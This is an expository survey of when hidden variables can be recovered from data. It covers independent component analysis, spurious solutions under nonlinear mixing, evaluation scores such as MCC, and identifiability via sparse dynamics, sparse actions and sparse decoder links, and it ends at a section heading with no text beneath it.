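# Recovering latent variables by assuming sparse or independent mechanisms

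## What does it take to recover hidden variables, and why is statistical independence not enough?

A latent variable is a quantity that isn't measured directly but helps generate the data that are. For example, the positions of objects in a scene help determine the pixels of a photograph, and the voices in a room help determine what the microphones there record. Statisticians, and more recently machine learning researchers, have tried for decades to infer latent variables from such data. Many different sets of latent variables can explain the same data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind does not narrow them down. One family of results removes this ambiguity by assuming that the latent variables interact sparsely, that each affects few of the observations, or that each changes the observations in its own direction. A separate and harder question is whether such assumptions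 describe the world or only select a convenient description of it.

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, consider two people speaking at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices s₁ and s₂, x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂ and x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂, where the weights depend on each speaker's distance from each microphone. If we knew the four weights, we could solve the two equations for the voices. But only the recordings are known, so both the weights and the voices have to be inferred from them.

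The general form of the problem is x = f(s), where s = (s₁, …, sₙ) lists the latent variables ("latents"), x lists the observations, and f is the mixing function, also called the decoder in machine learning. For a photograph of a ball, s might hold the ball's horizontal and vertical position, and f would describe how light and the camera turn those two numbers into thousands of pixel values. Most of the theory below assumes that x and s have the same number of entries and that f is smooth and invertible.

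The Jacobian of f is the matrix of its partial derivatives. Column i shows how the observations respond to a small change in latent i. If the ball moves slightly to the right, only the pixels along its edges change, so the column for horizontal position is non-zero at those pixels and zero elsewhere. If f is linear, the Jacobian is the table of weights and is the same at every point. Otherwise, it varies from point to point.

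### What counts as recovery

A model is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines its parameters. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a small example. If a biased coin is flipped many times, the share of heads reveals the probability of heads, so that model is identifiable. Now suppose a computer produces each flip by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing "heads" if the number is positive. This model is not identifiable, because the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so no estimation method can tell them apart, however many flips it uses.

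Latent variables cannot be identified exactly. We cannot tell from the recordings which speaker is number one, or how loud a speaker was at the source, since doubling s₁ and halving its weights leaves both recordings unchanged. If f is nonlinear, even more is undetermined, because any invertible function of a single latent, such as its cube, can replace that latent if f changes to match. The realistic goal is therefore to recover the latents up to relabelling and rescaling, meaning that each learned latent is an invertible function of exactly one true latent, but the order and scale remain unknown. A model that fits the data perfectly but whose latents mix the true ones is called a spurious solution.

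### Why the linear case works

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the latents are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others. For linear mixing, this is almost enough to recover them. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) restates Comon's classical 1994 theorem. If the observations are x = As for an invertible matrix A, the latents s are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian, then the distribution of x determines the latents up to their order and a constant factor for each.

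Plotting the data helps explain the condition about Gaussians. Hyvärinen and Oja take two latents that are uniform on a square and mix them into x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂. The mixed data fill a parallelogram whose edges run in the directions (2, 2) and (3, 1), which are the columns of A, so in this case one could read the mixing off a scatter plot. Two independent Gaussian latents of equal variance instead form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, so the rotation can't be recovered from the data.

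Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof of this. After everything is rescaled to unit variance, the true latents and a rival set can differ only by a rotation or reflection A. If the rivals are also independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. This means that ADAᵀ is diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix containing the second derivative of each true latent's log density. If the entries of D all differ, A can only reorder the latents and flip their signs. For a non-Gaussian latent, the second derivative varies from point to point, so we can choose a point where the entries differ. For a Gaussian of unit variance, it equals −1 everywhere. One Gaussian latent is still allowed, because we can choose a point where the other entries differ from −1. But two Gaussian latents give two entries that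 are equal at every point, and any rotation within that pair produces latents that are also independent.

### The Darmois construction

Once f may be any smooth invertible function, independence loses nearly all its force. Darmois found a way in 1952 to manufacture independent variables out of any data whatever. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, set it out as a recursion:

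1. Replace the first observation by its cumulative distribution function, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁). This is the rank of x₁ among all cases, as a fraction, and it is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of x₁.
2. Replace the second by its conditional distribution function, y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). This is the rank of x₂ among the cases that share the same x₁. It is uniform for every value of x₁, and so it is independent of y₁.
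3. Rank x₃ among the cases that share both x₁ and x₂, and continue in this way to the last observation.

The procedure resembles Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, but it uses conditional ranks instead of subtraction. It produces n independent variables from which one can rebuild x exactly.

A two-variable example shows the problem. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each exponentially distributed with mean 1, and let x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂. Given the sum x₁, the difference x₂ is uniform between −x₁ and x₁. Its conditional rank is therefore y₂ = (x₂ + x₁)/(2x₁), which equals s₁/(s₁ + s₂), the first latent's share of the sum. The construction's other output, y₁ = 1 − (1 + x₁)e^(−x₁), depends only on the sum. These two outputs are statistically independent and together reproduce the data exactly, yet each depends on both s₁ and s₂. Linear ICA would have recovered s₁ and s₂, because the true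 mixing is linear and the latents are not Gaussian. They become unrecoverable only when nonlinear decoders are also allowed.

Someone who knows the true model can identify the spurious solution from its Jacobian. Since y₁ depends only on x₁, the decoder from y to x has a triangular Jacobian, in which x₁ depends only on y₁ and x₂ depends on both y₁ and y₂. In the true model, x₁ depends on both s₁ and s₂, so y₁ and y₂ cannot be merely relabelled and rescaled versions of them.

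Taking the observations in a different order yields another such solution. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that one can also transform the data first in almost any way, take the first coordinate of the result as an independent component, and use the construction to find the other. Assuming non-Gaussian latents does not rule these solutions out, because applying a further function to each variable separately can give it any chosen distribution, including that of the true latents. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction and proved that infinitely many solutions always exist if the mixing function is unrestricted. Hyvärinen qualifies this result in *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, where he says the solution is highly non-unique if the data have no temporal structure. The 1999 paper also proposed an identifiable version of the problem that strongly restricts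 the nonlinearity.

### The rotated-Gaussian transformation

We can construct another family of spurious solutions from the true latents. We pass each latent through its own cumulative distribution function and then through the inverse of the Gaussian one, which makes it a standard Gaussian. Because the latents are independent, rotating them now leaves their joint distribution unchanged. We rotate them and then undo the first two steps for each coordinate. The new latents have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones, and a decoder that reverses the whole transformation and then applies f produces exactly the same data.

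Two latents that are uniform between 0 and 1 can be mixed by converting them to a Gaussian scale, rotating them by 45 degrees, and converting them back. The point (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0) on the Gaussian scale, stays there when rotated, and returns to (0.5, 0.5). The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), rotates to (0.91, 0.91), and returns as (0.82, 0.82). Changing only the first latent therefore changes both new ones. Any other angle also mixes the latents, except multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap them or reverse their direction.

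Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) based the impossibility theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* on this transformation. A representation is disentangled if each learned coordinate follows one underlying factor. They proved that, for any two or more independent latents that have a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution yet make every new latent depend on every old one at almost every point. The proof follows the steps above but replaces the rotation with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. Suppose a method finds the true latents from x alone. If the entangled latents were the true ones instead, the data would look identical, so the method would return the same answer and be wrong.

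Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that the task can be done in practice, since real data may have structure that a learner could exploit. Their point was that this requires assumptions about both the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, applying six methods to seven image data sets. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns an encoder and a decoder together, with an added penalty to promote disentanglement. Random seeds and penalty settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to tell good models from bad ones without access to the true factors. This is roughly what one would expect if the objective does not favour the true latents over rotated versions of them. The experiment has little bearing on methods that rely on other kinds of structure.

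Replacing the independence assumption with some other fixed distribution over the latents does not help. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that a model with any unconditional distribution over its latents is unidentifiable when the decoder is unrestricted.

### Auxiliary variables and their price

One fix is to leave f unrestricted and observe an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label, a time index or the previous observation. The distribution of the latents changes with u, but the latents are independent of one another given u, so each value of u adds independence conditions on the same f. The proofs compare the log density of the data under different values of u, which cancels the Jacobian term because it is the same for all of them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen,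 Sasaki and Turner, 2018) proves that n latents can be recovered up to relabelling and rescaling, but the theorem requires 2n + 1 distinct values of u, so ten latents need 21. These values must also affect the latents in sufficiently different ways, which the paper describes as its only assumption that is not mild. If each latent follows an exponential family with k parameters, nk + 1 values are enough, but this recovers functions of the latents only up to an unknown linear mixing. In addition, u can't be computed from x itself, because this generally destroys the conditional independence. *I Don't Need u* (Willetts and Paige, 2021) points out that when the model is a variational autoencoder, the guarantee also assumes infinite data, an infinitely flexible network and training that reaches the global optimum.

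### Measuring recovery

No training run meets those conditions exactly, so researchers test their methods on synthetic data for which they know the true latents. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Researchers compute the absolute correlation between every true latent and every learned one, match the latents one to one so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible, and average over the matched pairs. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) defines the score on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect recovery.

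Intermediate MCC values need careful interpretation. If two learned latents are a 45-degree rotation of two independent true ones with equal variance, every correlation is 0.71 in absolute value, and so is the MCC, even though no rotation could mix the latents more thoroughly. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore reports MCC alongside a linear R², the share of the true latents' variance that a linear function of the learned ones explains. The rotated model would have an R² of 1, which shows that it keeps all the information about the true latents and fails only to separate them. MCC can also understate recovery, because ordinary correlation measures only linear relationships. A learned latent that is the cube of a Gaussian true one counts as recovered by the definition above but scores 0.77.

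When latents are strongly correlated, a high MCC is weak evidence that a model has separated them. In a counterexample from *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a model recovers one of three latents correctly and returns mixtures of the other two. If each mixture is one of those latents plus half of the other, the MCC is 0.93 when the two latents are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, even though the mixing is the same.

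### Independence of mechanisms

The structural approaches constrain f itself, and some of them draw on the study of causation. The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that the process behind a set of variables consists of autonomous modules that neither inform nor influence one another. A module is, roughly, the rule by which a variable depends on its direct causes. In the room with the microphones, what the speakers say is one module and the acoustics are another, and knowing the acoustics doesn't help predict what the speakers say.

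Here, "independent" means that the modules arose separately. It cannot mean statistically independent, because statistical independence is a relation between quantities that vary from sample to sample, and the mixing function is fixed. In one formal version, each module is described by the shortest computer program that can describe it, and two modules are independent if the description of one does not help shorten the description of the other. Either kind of independence can hold without the other. For example, two people who take turns in a conversation produce statistically dependent signals, even if they chose their seats without regard to each other. Strangers talking on separate telephones produce statistically independent signals, but if they stand shoulder to shoulder, their voices reach the microphones in almost the same proportions.

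Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so researchers use substitutes. Gresele and colleagues showed that one established substitute fails for latent variables. It requires the density of the cause to be uncorrelated with the logarithm of the factor by which f locally expands or shrinks volume. This is a reasonable test when the cause is observable. When the cause is latent, the Darmois construction gives a spurious solution with uniformly distributed causes, which satisfies this requirement because a constant density is uncorrelated with everything. Gresele and colleagues concluded that the principle has to apply within the mixing function, to the separate contributions of the latents.

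### Restricting the admissible models

Identifiability is always relative to a set of admissible models, each a pair of a mixing function and a latent distribution. Auxiliary variables shrink this set by restricting the distributions, while linear ICA shrinks it by requiring the mixing function to be linear. The linearity requirement rules out the spurious solutions that the rotated-Gaussian transformation produces from non-Gaussian latents, because their decoders are nonlinear. When the latents are Gaussian, the transformation is just a rotation, so the decoder stays linear and the spurious solution remains, which explains why linear ICA has an exception for Gaussian latents.

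It is hard to tell in advance how many functions must be excluded. Buchholz and colleagues proved that spurious solutions remain even if f must preserve volume. Requiring the Jacobian to be an orthogonal matrix everywhere, with perpendicular columns of length one, is too restrictive, since Hyvärinen and colleagues show that only linear functions plus a constant satisfy it. The post-nonlinear model, from the older literature, is a workable compromise in which the latents mix linearly and each observation is then distorted separately. This model suits recordings from microphones with faulty amplifiers, but it hardly suits photographs.

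Newer proposals are meant to cover wider classes of models. Mechanism sparsity requires each latent to depend on few earlier latents or actions. Structural sparsity requires many entries of the Jacobian to be always zero, in a pattern that separates the latents. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) requires the Jacobian's columns to be orthogonal but allows them any length. Each proposal needs a proof that the spurious solutions violate its assumption, and even a complete proof applies to a data set only if the process that generated the data satisfies that assumption.

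## How can sparse dynamics and sparse actions single out the latent variables?

Mechanism sparsity applies to data that unfold over time. Suppose a camera films a tree, a remote-controlled robot and a ball, and we record the commands sent to the robot. Each object's next position depends on only a few things. The tree stays still. The robot follows its commands unless it runs into the tree. The ball moves when the robot kicks it, and it bounces off the tree. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) use this scene as their main example in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that fits the video perfectly with the fewest such dependencies recovers the three positions up to relabelling and rescaling.

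### The model

At each time step t, the observation is x(t) = f(s(t)) plus Gaussian noise. The mixing function f is smooth and invertible but otherwise unrestricted, and there may be more observations than latents, as there are with pixels. The latents s(t) depend on earlier latents and actions, and two graphs describe these dependencies. The temporal graph has a link from latent j to latent i if j affects later values of i. The action graph has a link from an action to each latent it affects. In the scene above, the temporal graph has six of nine possible links: one from each object to itself, one from the tree to the robot, and one each from the tree and the robot to the ball. The action graph has a single link, from the commands to the robot. The learner has to estimate both graphs along with f.

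The latents at time t are assumed to be independent of one another given the past, so no latent can affect another within the same time step. This is reasonable if the frames are close together, because physical influences take time to travel. With a slow camera, the robot could hit the ball and send it away between two frames, and the assumption would fail.

### Comparing different pasts

The first half of the proof shows that the learned latents are a linear mixture of the true ones. The argument is easiest to follow when each latent, given the earlier latents and actions, is Gaussian with variance one, so that this past changes only its mean. Let s be the vector of current latents, h the past, and m(h) the mean of s given h. The log density of s given h is s·m(h) − ½|s|² − ½|m(h)|² plus a constant. Subtracting the log density of the same s given another past h₀ cancels the |s|² terms and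 leaves s·(m(h) − m(h₀)) plus a number that doesn't depend on s.

Now suppose a second model, with latents ŝ and means m̂, fits the data equally well. The subtraction also cancels the Jacobian term that relates the two models' densities, as in the proofs for auxiliary variables, so s·(m(h) − m(h₀)) equals ŝ·(m̂(h) − m̂(h₀)) plus a constant. For n latents, n such comparisons give n linear equations. If the n differences in means are linearly independent, solving these equations gives s = Lŝ + b, where L is an invertible matrix and b is a vector.

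Lachapelle and colleagues call this condition on the means sufficient variability. For n latents, it requires n + 1 pasts whose means do not all lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension, so ten latents need 11 pasts. The theorem extends the one by Khemakhem and colleagues for observed auxiliary variables. Here, the past includes unobserved latents, so it can't serve as an auxiliary variable in the usual sense. The proof handles this by using the two decoders to translate one model's past into the other's.

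Time and actions therefore still serve as auxiliary information. Shuffling the frames and deleting the record of commands would leave no pasts to compare, and the spurious solutions of nonlinear ICA would return. Mechanism sparsity weakens the need for auxiliary information by removing the matrix L, which earlier methods could remove only if the past affected the latents in richer ways.

In the Gaussian case above, both sets of latents have variance one, so L can only be a rotation or a reflection. The same ambiguity prevents linear ICA from recovering Gaussian latents. Khemakhem and colleagues had presented this case as a counterexample to a stronger version of their own result. For Gaussian latents whose means depend on the past, their method needs the past to change the variances as well. Lachapelle and colleagues consider this implausible in a nearly deterministic scene, where the past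 determines where the robot will be but has little effect on how uncertain its position is.

### Why mixed latents need more links

The second half of the proof uses the graphs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the means with respect to earlier latents. Its entry in row i and column j is always zero if the temporal graph has no link from j to i. The first half also relates the two models' means. In the Gaussian case, differentiating that relation gives Ĵ = LᵀJL, where Ĵ is the learned model's matrix. If L mixes the latents, some of the zeros in J usually become nonzero in Ĵ.

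An appendix to the 2021 paper gives a simple version of the scene without the ball. The tree doesn't move. The robot keeps its last velocity, adjusted by the action, so its expected next position is 2r(t−1) − r(t−2) + a(t−1), where r is its position and a is the action. If this would take it through the tree, it stops beside the tree. The true temporal graph has three links: tree to tree, tree to robot and robot to robot. While the robot moves freely, J has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). After a 45-degree rotation of the two latents, Ĵ has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). All four entries are non-zero, so the rotated latents need four links instead of three.

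The general proof requires a second kind of variability. As the state changes, J must take enough different values to span all matrices with the true graph's pattern of zeros. We can then combine these values to isolate each link's effect. Suppose the true latent i is a mixture of two learned latents, and the true latent j is a mixture of three. The link from j to i then becomes six links in the learned graph, because each of the three learned latents must affect each of the two.

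Because L is invertible, we can also pair every true latent with a different learned latent that contributes to it. The learned graph must therefore contain a relabelled copy of the true graph. If we require the learned graph to have no more links than the true one, it must equal that copy. Any mixing that remains cannot add links.

The simplified scene passes the variability test because of the collisions. Its three links require three linearly independent matrices. One comes from the robot moving freely and one from the robot touching the tree, when J has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0). The third comes from the robot's dependence on its position two steps earlier, which gives a matrix with −1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. The action graph must meet a similar condition, which is that each action affects its targets in enough different ways to separate them.

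If variability fails, the sparsest graph can be the wrong one. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of linear models where this happens. A small member of the family has two latents with Gaussian noise of equal variance. The first has mean 0.5s₁ + 0.3s₂ + a and the second has mean 0.3s₁ + 0.5s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the latents' previous values and a is an action. This model has four temporal links and one action link.

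Taking the sum and difference of the latents, each divided by √2, gives new latents that evolve separately, with coefficients 0.8 and 0.2. The action affects both. Their noise is still independent, because the original noise is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and rotating it doesn't change its distribution. This spurious solution fits the data perfectly with two temporal links and two action links, a total of one fewer than in the true model. In a linear model J is constant, so its values span at most one dimension, but the proof needs them to span as many dimensions as there are temporal links. The theorem therefore does not apply to linear dynamics with more than one temporal link.

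### The graphical criterion

Even with sufficient variability, some mixing can remain. The true latent i can still contain the learned counterpart of another latent j, but only if j has every parent, child and action that i has, so that mixing j into i adds no links. A latent's parents are the latents that affect it at a later time, and its children are the latents it affects.

Lachapelle and colleagues exclude this possibility with a graphical criterion. For every latent, it must be possible to choose some sets of parents, some sets of children and some sets of action targets whose intersection contains that latent and nothing else. The tree, the robot and the ball satisfy it without any help from the actions:

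| Latent | Parents | Children | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | tree | tree, robot, ball | the tree's parents |
| Robot | tree, robot | robot, ball | the overlap of the robot's parents and children |
| Ball | tree, robot, ball | ball | the ball's children |

By the same reasoning, the criterion holds for any graph in which every latent affects its own future and influence between any two different latents runs in at most one direction. Each latent is then one of its own parents and one of its own children. No other latent can be both its parent and its child, because the two would then affect each other. Older time-series methods often assumed the simplest such graph, in which each latent affects only itself.

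However, many physical interactions are mutual, as when two balls collide and both change course. Mutual influence can still satisfy the criterion, depending on the rest of the graph. For example, suppose four objects form a ring, and each affects itself and its two neighbours. The parents of the first object are then the first, second and fourth. Intersecting this set with the parents of the second object (the first, second and third) and the parents of the fourth (the first, third and fourth) leaves only the first object. By symmetry, we can isolate every object in this way.

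The criterion fails for three such objects in a row. The parents of an object at either end are itself and the middle object, and both are also parents of the middle object. No intersection isolates the end object, so its learned latent may contain some of the middle object's position. For each end object, the middle object has a parent that the end object lacks, so the theory guarantees the middle object's recovery.

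Actions alone can satisfy the criterion, even if no action affects only one latent. Suppose there are three latents, and one action affects the first and second, another affects the first and third, and another affects the second and third. The first two actions have only the first latent in common, and the other two pairs of actions isolate the second and third latents in the same way.

### Actions with unknown targets

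The actions can be either commands or labels for experimental conditions. With labels, an action vector of all zeros means that no intervention is applied, and a vector with a single 1 in position l means that the lth intervention is applied. The action graph then shows which latents each intervention changes. The method needs the label of each intervention but not its targets, because it estimates the targets as part of the graph.

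Schölkopf and colleagues proposed in 2021 that when circumstances change, usually only a few of the mechanisms behind the data change. They called this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. In this model, it amounts to assuming that the action graph is sparse. The theorem gives conditions under which the hypothesis is enough to recover the latents, but it does not show that real changes are sparse.

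The easiest case is one intervention for each latent. If the latents have no temporal links, each intervention only needs to shift the mean or the variance of its target. An intervention that affects two latents at once is harder to use. Lachapelle and colleagues show that it fails the variability condition without temporal links, because comparing the distributions with and without the intervention gives only one vector for each value of the latents, and one vector cannot span two dimensions.

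One way around this is to have several different interventions and know that they share the same targets, without knowing what the targets are. The other is to have dynamics. For example, if an intervention freezes two latents, its effect depends on how they would otherwise have moved, which varies with the past. Even dense temporal links can therefore help an action graph to separate the latents.

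Other work on causal representation learning, which tries to recover latents and the causal links between them, allows latents to affect one another within the same time step. According to Lachapelle and colleagues, its results for data without a time dimension are limited to interventions on one latent at a time, so neither approach covers every case the other does. The restriction to single targets may matter more to a biologist whose drug affects several genes at once, while the ban on effects within a time step may matter more to an economist with annual data.

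### Which latents stay mixed

The original theorem does not guarantee full recovery if the graphical criterion fails for even one latent. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) extends it to every graph by dropping the criterion while keeping the variability assumptions and the requirement of a sparsest graph. Then, as discussed earlier, a true latent i can depend on the learned counterpart of j only if j has all of i's parents, children and actions. If this rules out such dependence for every pair of latents, recovery is complete. Otherwise, the graph shows which pairs may still be mixed, an outcome the paper calls partial disentanglement.

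In an example from the 2026 paper, the robot chases the ball, which adds a link from the ball to the robot. The robot and the ball now have the same parents (all three objects) and the same children (the robot and the ball), so the model may learn two mixtures of their positions instead of the positions themselves. The tree remains separate because it has different parents and children.

The commands help because they affect the robot but not the ball. By the same rule, the robot's position can no longer depend on the learned latent for the ball, so the theory guarantees that one learned latent corresponds to the robot alone. The ball shares all of its temporal links with the robot and has no actions of its own, so its learned latent may still contain some of the robot's position. Adding an action that affects only the ball would rule this out.

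Partial recovery can be enough. For example, an object's position in a plane has two coordinates, and the choice of axes is often arbitrary. If both coordinates have the same links, sparsity can't determine the axes, but it can still separate this object's position from those of other objects. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien give this as a typical use of their result.

### Dropping the assumption about distributions

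These proofs assume that each latent, given the past, follows a distribution from an exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian. This makes the map between true and learned latents linear, or linear after a fixed transformation of each latent. Lachapelle and colleagues removed the assumption in 2026. Without it, the map can be any smooth invertible function, and the proof has to control its Jacobian at every point.

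The proof uses second derivatives of the log density of the latents. The latents are independent given the past, so their log density is a sum with one term per latent. Differentiating it with respect to latent i and then an action gives zero unless the action affects latent i, so the table of these derivatives has the same zeros as the action graph. The corresponding table for the learned model equals the true one multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of the map between the two sets of latents. If this Jacobian mixes latents with different links, the learned table has too many non-zero entries. Differentiating with respect to earlier latents gives the same result for the temporal graph, except that the Jacobian appears on both sides of the table, as L does in the Gaussian case.

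The more general result assumes less about the distributions but requires a stronger variability condition on the temporal graph. The proof compares the Jacobian at two time steps and simplifies the equation by setting the latents at those times to the same value. If the next state depends only on the current one and there are no actions, this leaves a single matrix of derivatives at each point. A single matrix spans at most one dimension, so the condition fails for any temporal graph with more than one link. Meeting the condition requires either actions (or some other auxiliary variable) or dynamics in which the effect of the last state depends on the one before it. With a one-parameter exponential family, dynamics that depend only on the current state can be enough.

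### The estimator and the simulations

To apply the theory, Lachapelle and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder with a model of the dynamics. For each latent, a separate network predicts its next value from the previous latents and the actions, and a binary mask blocks some of these inputs. The masks represent the learned graphs, where each unblocked input is a link. Since gradient descent can't switch a link on or off directly, the method learns a probability for each link and samples the masks during training. Training starts with almost every link on, and the objective subtracts a penalty for each remaining link.

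The penalty must be large enough to remove surplus links but not so large that it deletes real ones. In practice nobody can tune it against the true latents, so Lachapelle and colleagues trained models from several random seeds for each setting, measured how well the latents of every pair of models matched, and favoured the setting with the best agreement. They also excluded graphs with fewer than ten links, because each of the ten latents in their tests needed at least one.

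In these tests, a random neural network turned the ten latents into 20 observed numbers, and each data set had a million examples. In two data sets the latents depended only on their previous values, and in two others only on actions. The researchers ran every configuration with five random seeds and compared the new method with established ones. Most of the established methods achieved a high linear R² but a low MCC. Without the penalty, the new method did about as well as they did, but with the selected penalty it did clearly better on all four data sets. These results match the proof, in which fitting the data gives the latents up to a linear mixture and sparsity then undoes the mixing.

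They also generated data that violated the assumptions. In some data sets the effects of the past or of the actions were linear, in others groups of latents shared all their links, and in others the variances changed as well as the means. The penalty still improved the MCC, although by less than before, in every case except linear temporal dynamics, where a spurious solution can have fewer links than the truth. The penalty also helped on random graphs, except when each link had a 75 per cent chance of being present. High noise reduced performance on the temporal data but not on the action data.

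Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien tested partial recovery on similar data, with two temporal graphs and two action graphs that fail the criterion. They replaced the penalty with an upper limit on the number of links, which starts at the maximum and falls during training. To score the models, they predicted each true latent by linear regression, first from all the learned latents and then only from those that the theory allows it to depend on. Without the limit on links, the restricted regression gave an average correlation of between 0.70 and 0.83 across the four graphs, while the unrestricted one gave at least 0.95. With the limit, both were close to 1, so the latents that the theory excludes added almost nothing to the prediction. The learned graphs had between 0.4 and 5.6 wrong links on average. The MCC remained clearly below the other two scores, as expected when some latents cannot be separated.

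These experiments support the theory on data that researchers built to suit it. They always gave the learner the true number of latents, and in the tests of partial recovery they also gave it the true number of links. None of the observations were images, even though the motivating example is a video. In a real video of the scene, the ball could also disappear behind the tree or the robot. A single frame would then not show where the ball is, so f would not be invertible and the theorem would not apply. A person would infer the ball's position from earlier frames, but the theory provides no way to do this.

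### Interactions that come and go

The graphs in these results are fixed, so they include a link if one latent ever affects another. In the simplified scene, the tree affects the robot only when they touch, but the temporal graph contains this link at every moment. This does no harm when there are few objects and most of them can't affect one another. With ten balls on a billiard table, hardly any are touching at a given moment, but any ball may eventually hit any other, so the temporal graph has all 100 possible links. Every latent then has the same parents and the same children, and without suitable actions the theorem doesn't guarantee any separation of the latents.

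The rarity of contact is probably the most obvious way in which physical interactions are sparse, so ignoring it seems wasteful. Lachapelle and colleagues suggested in 2021 formalising it as contextual sparsity, where objects interact only in particular situations. The graph would then depend on the state, which would complicate the proof, because the argument that mixing adds links relies on combining derivatives from many states that all share one pattern of zeros.

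The theorems also do not use the influence of latents on actions. Someone steering the robot towards the ball chooses commands based on where both objects are, so the commands carry information about those positions. The model describes how the latents respond to actions, but not how the actions are chosen. Lachapelle and colleagues allow the choice of action to depend on the current latents, provided that every action remains possible in every state. A driver who always turned left when the ball was on the left would violate this condition, and the data would contain no examples of the robot turning right in that situation.

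## How can sparse links from latent variables to observations single them out?

Mechanism sparsity needs data that unfold over time or a record of actions. A table of film ratings has neither. Each row is a viewer, each column is a film, and the latents might be the viewer's tastes for science fiction, animation and so on. It is plausible that the links from latents to observations are sparse here, because a taste for animation affects how someone rates *Toy Story* but probably not how they rate *Alien*. The missing links appear as zeros in the Jacobian of the mixing function, where the nonzero entries in row i show which latents affect observation i, the rating of film i.

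### Anchor features

The strongest version of the assumption is that every latent has some observations that depend on it alone. These observations are called anchor features. An example is a word that writers use for only one topic. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, assume that each latent has at least two anchor features that respond to it in the same way. Their method doesn't require knowing in advance which observations are the anchors.

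If we knew which features were anchors, recovering the latents would be easy, because each anchor is a noisy function of a single latent. The harder part of the proof is finding the anchors from the covariances between observations. Under some further conditions, an anchor covaries more strongly with the other anchor of the same latent than with any non-anchor. One condition is that each latent's variance exceeds its covariance with any other latent. If every article about sport also discussed politics, and vice versa, a sports word would be as correlated with a politics word as with another sports word, and we couldn't separate the two topics. The latents may still be correlated to a lesser degree, which ordinary ICA does not allow.

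*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (Moran and Krishnan, 2026) gives a stronger proof. Suppose two anchor features respond to their latent in ways that differ only by a factor c. Their covariances with any third observation then also differ by c, so their rows in the correlation matrix are proportional if we ignore the entries for the pair itself. Further assumptions ensure that no other rows are proportional, so the correlation matrix is enough to identify the anchors and the number of latents. The proof then recovers the distribution of the latents up to relabelling and rescaling, the full pattern of links, and the noise in each observation. It requires the anchors' responses to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. Each anchor must also correlate with another observation besides its partner, so the theorem does not cover a latent that is independent of all the others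 and affects only two observations.

Moran and colleagues developed the sparse variational autoencoder to fit such a model. Before producing each observation, its decoder multiplies the latents by weights specific to that observation, and a prior pushes most of these weights towards zero. In a small test, two latents with a correlation of 0.6 generated seven observations: z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin z₂ and 7z₁z₂, each with added noise. The model started with five latents, switched off three and recovered the other two. An ordinary variational autoencoder recovered the second latent fairly well but not the first. The 2021 theorem doesn't cover this test, since z₁ and 2z₁ are different functions, but the 2026 theorem allows for the factor of two. When the researchers varied the correlation, recovery declined only above 0.4.

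The true latents are unknown in real data sets, so the researchers compared predictions on held-out data instead. On ratings of 300 films, the sparse model had a negative log-likelihood of 170.9, against 175.9 for the ordinary autoencoder (lower is better). On counts of 500 words in about 10,000 abstracts, the figures were 245.0 and 252.6. The latents also looked sensible. One had its largest weights on *The Fifth Element*, *Alien*, *Gattaca* and *Aliens*, and another on four animated children's films. However, non-negative matrix factorisation, an older linear method, also found interpretable groups but predicted less well. The better predictions suggest that sparse links suit these data, but they don't show that the latents are the true ones.

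Moran and Krishnan extended the method to several studies that share some latents but not others, as when patients with different diseases have some gene activity in common. Their simulations had three studies, each with 1,000 samples, and used 100 observed features, eight shared latents and two latents specific to each study. Across 30 data sets, the method recovered the links well, even though it started with too many latents. The proof searches the correlation matrix for anchors, but the method instead uses a prior favouring sparse links, which the researchers found worked better in practice than fixing the anchors.

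All of this assumes that an observation depends on the same latents in every sample. That is reasonable for a gene or a film but, as Moran and colleagues point out, not for a pixel. If a ball can appear anywhere in a picture, its position affects each pixel in at least one image, so none of the Jacobian's entries for position is zero in every image.

### A criterion without anchors

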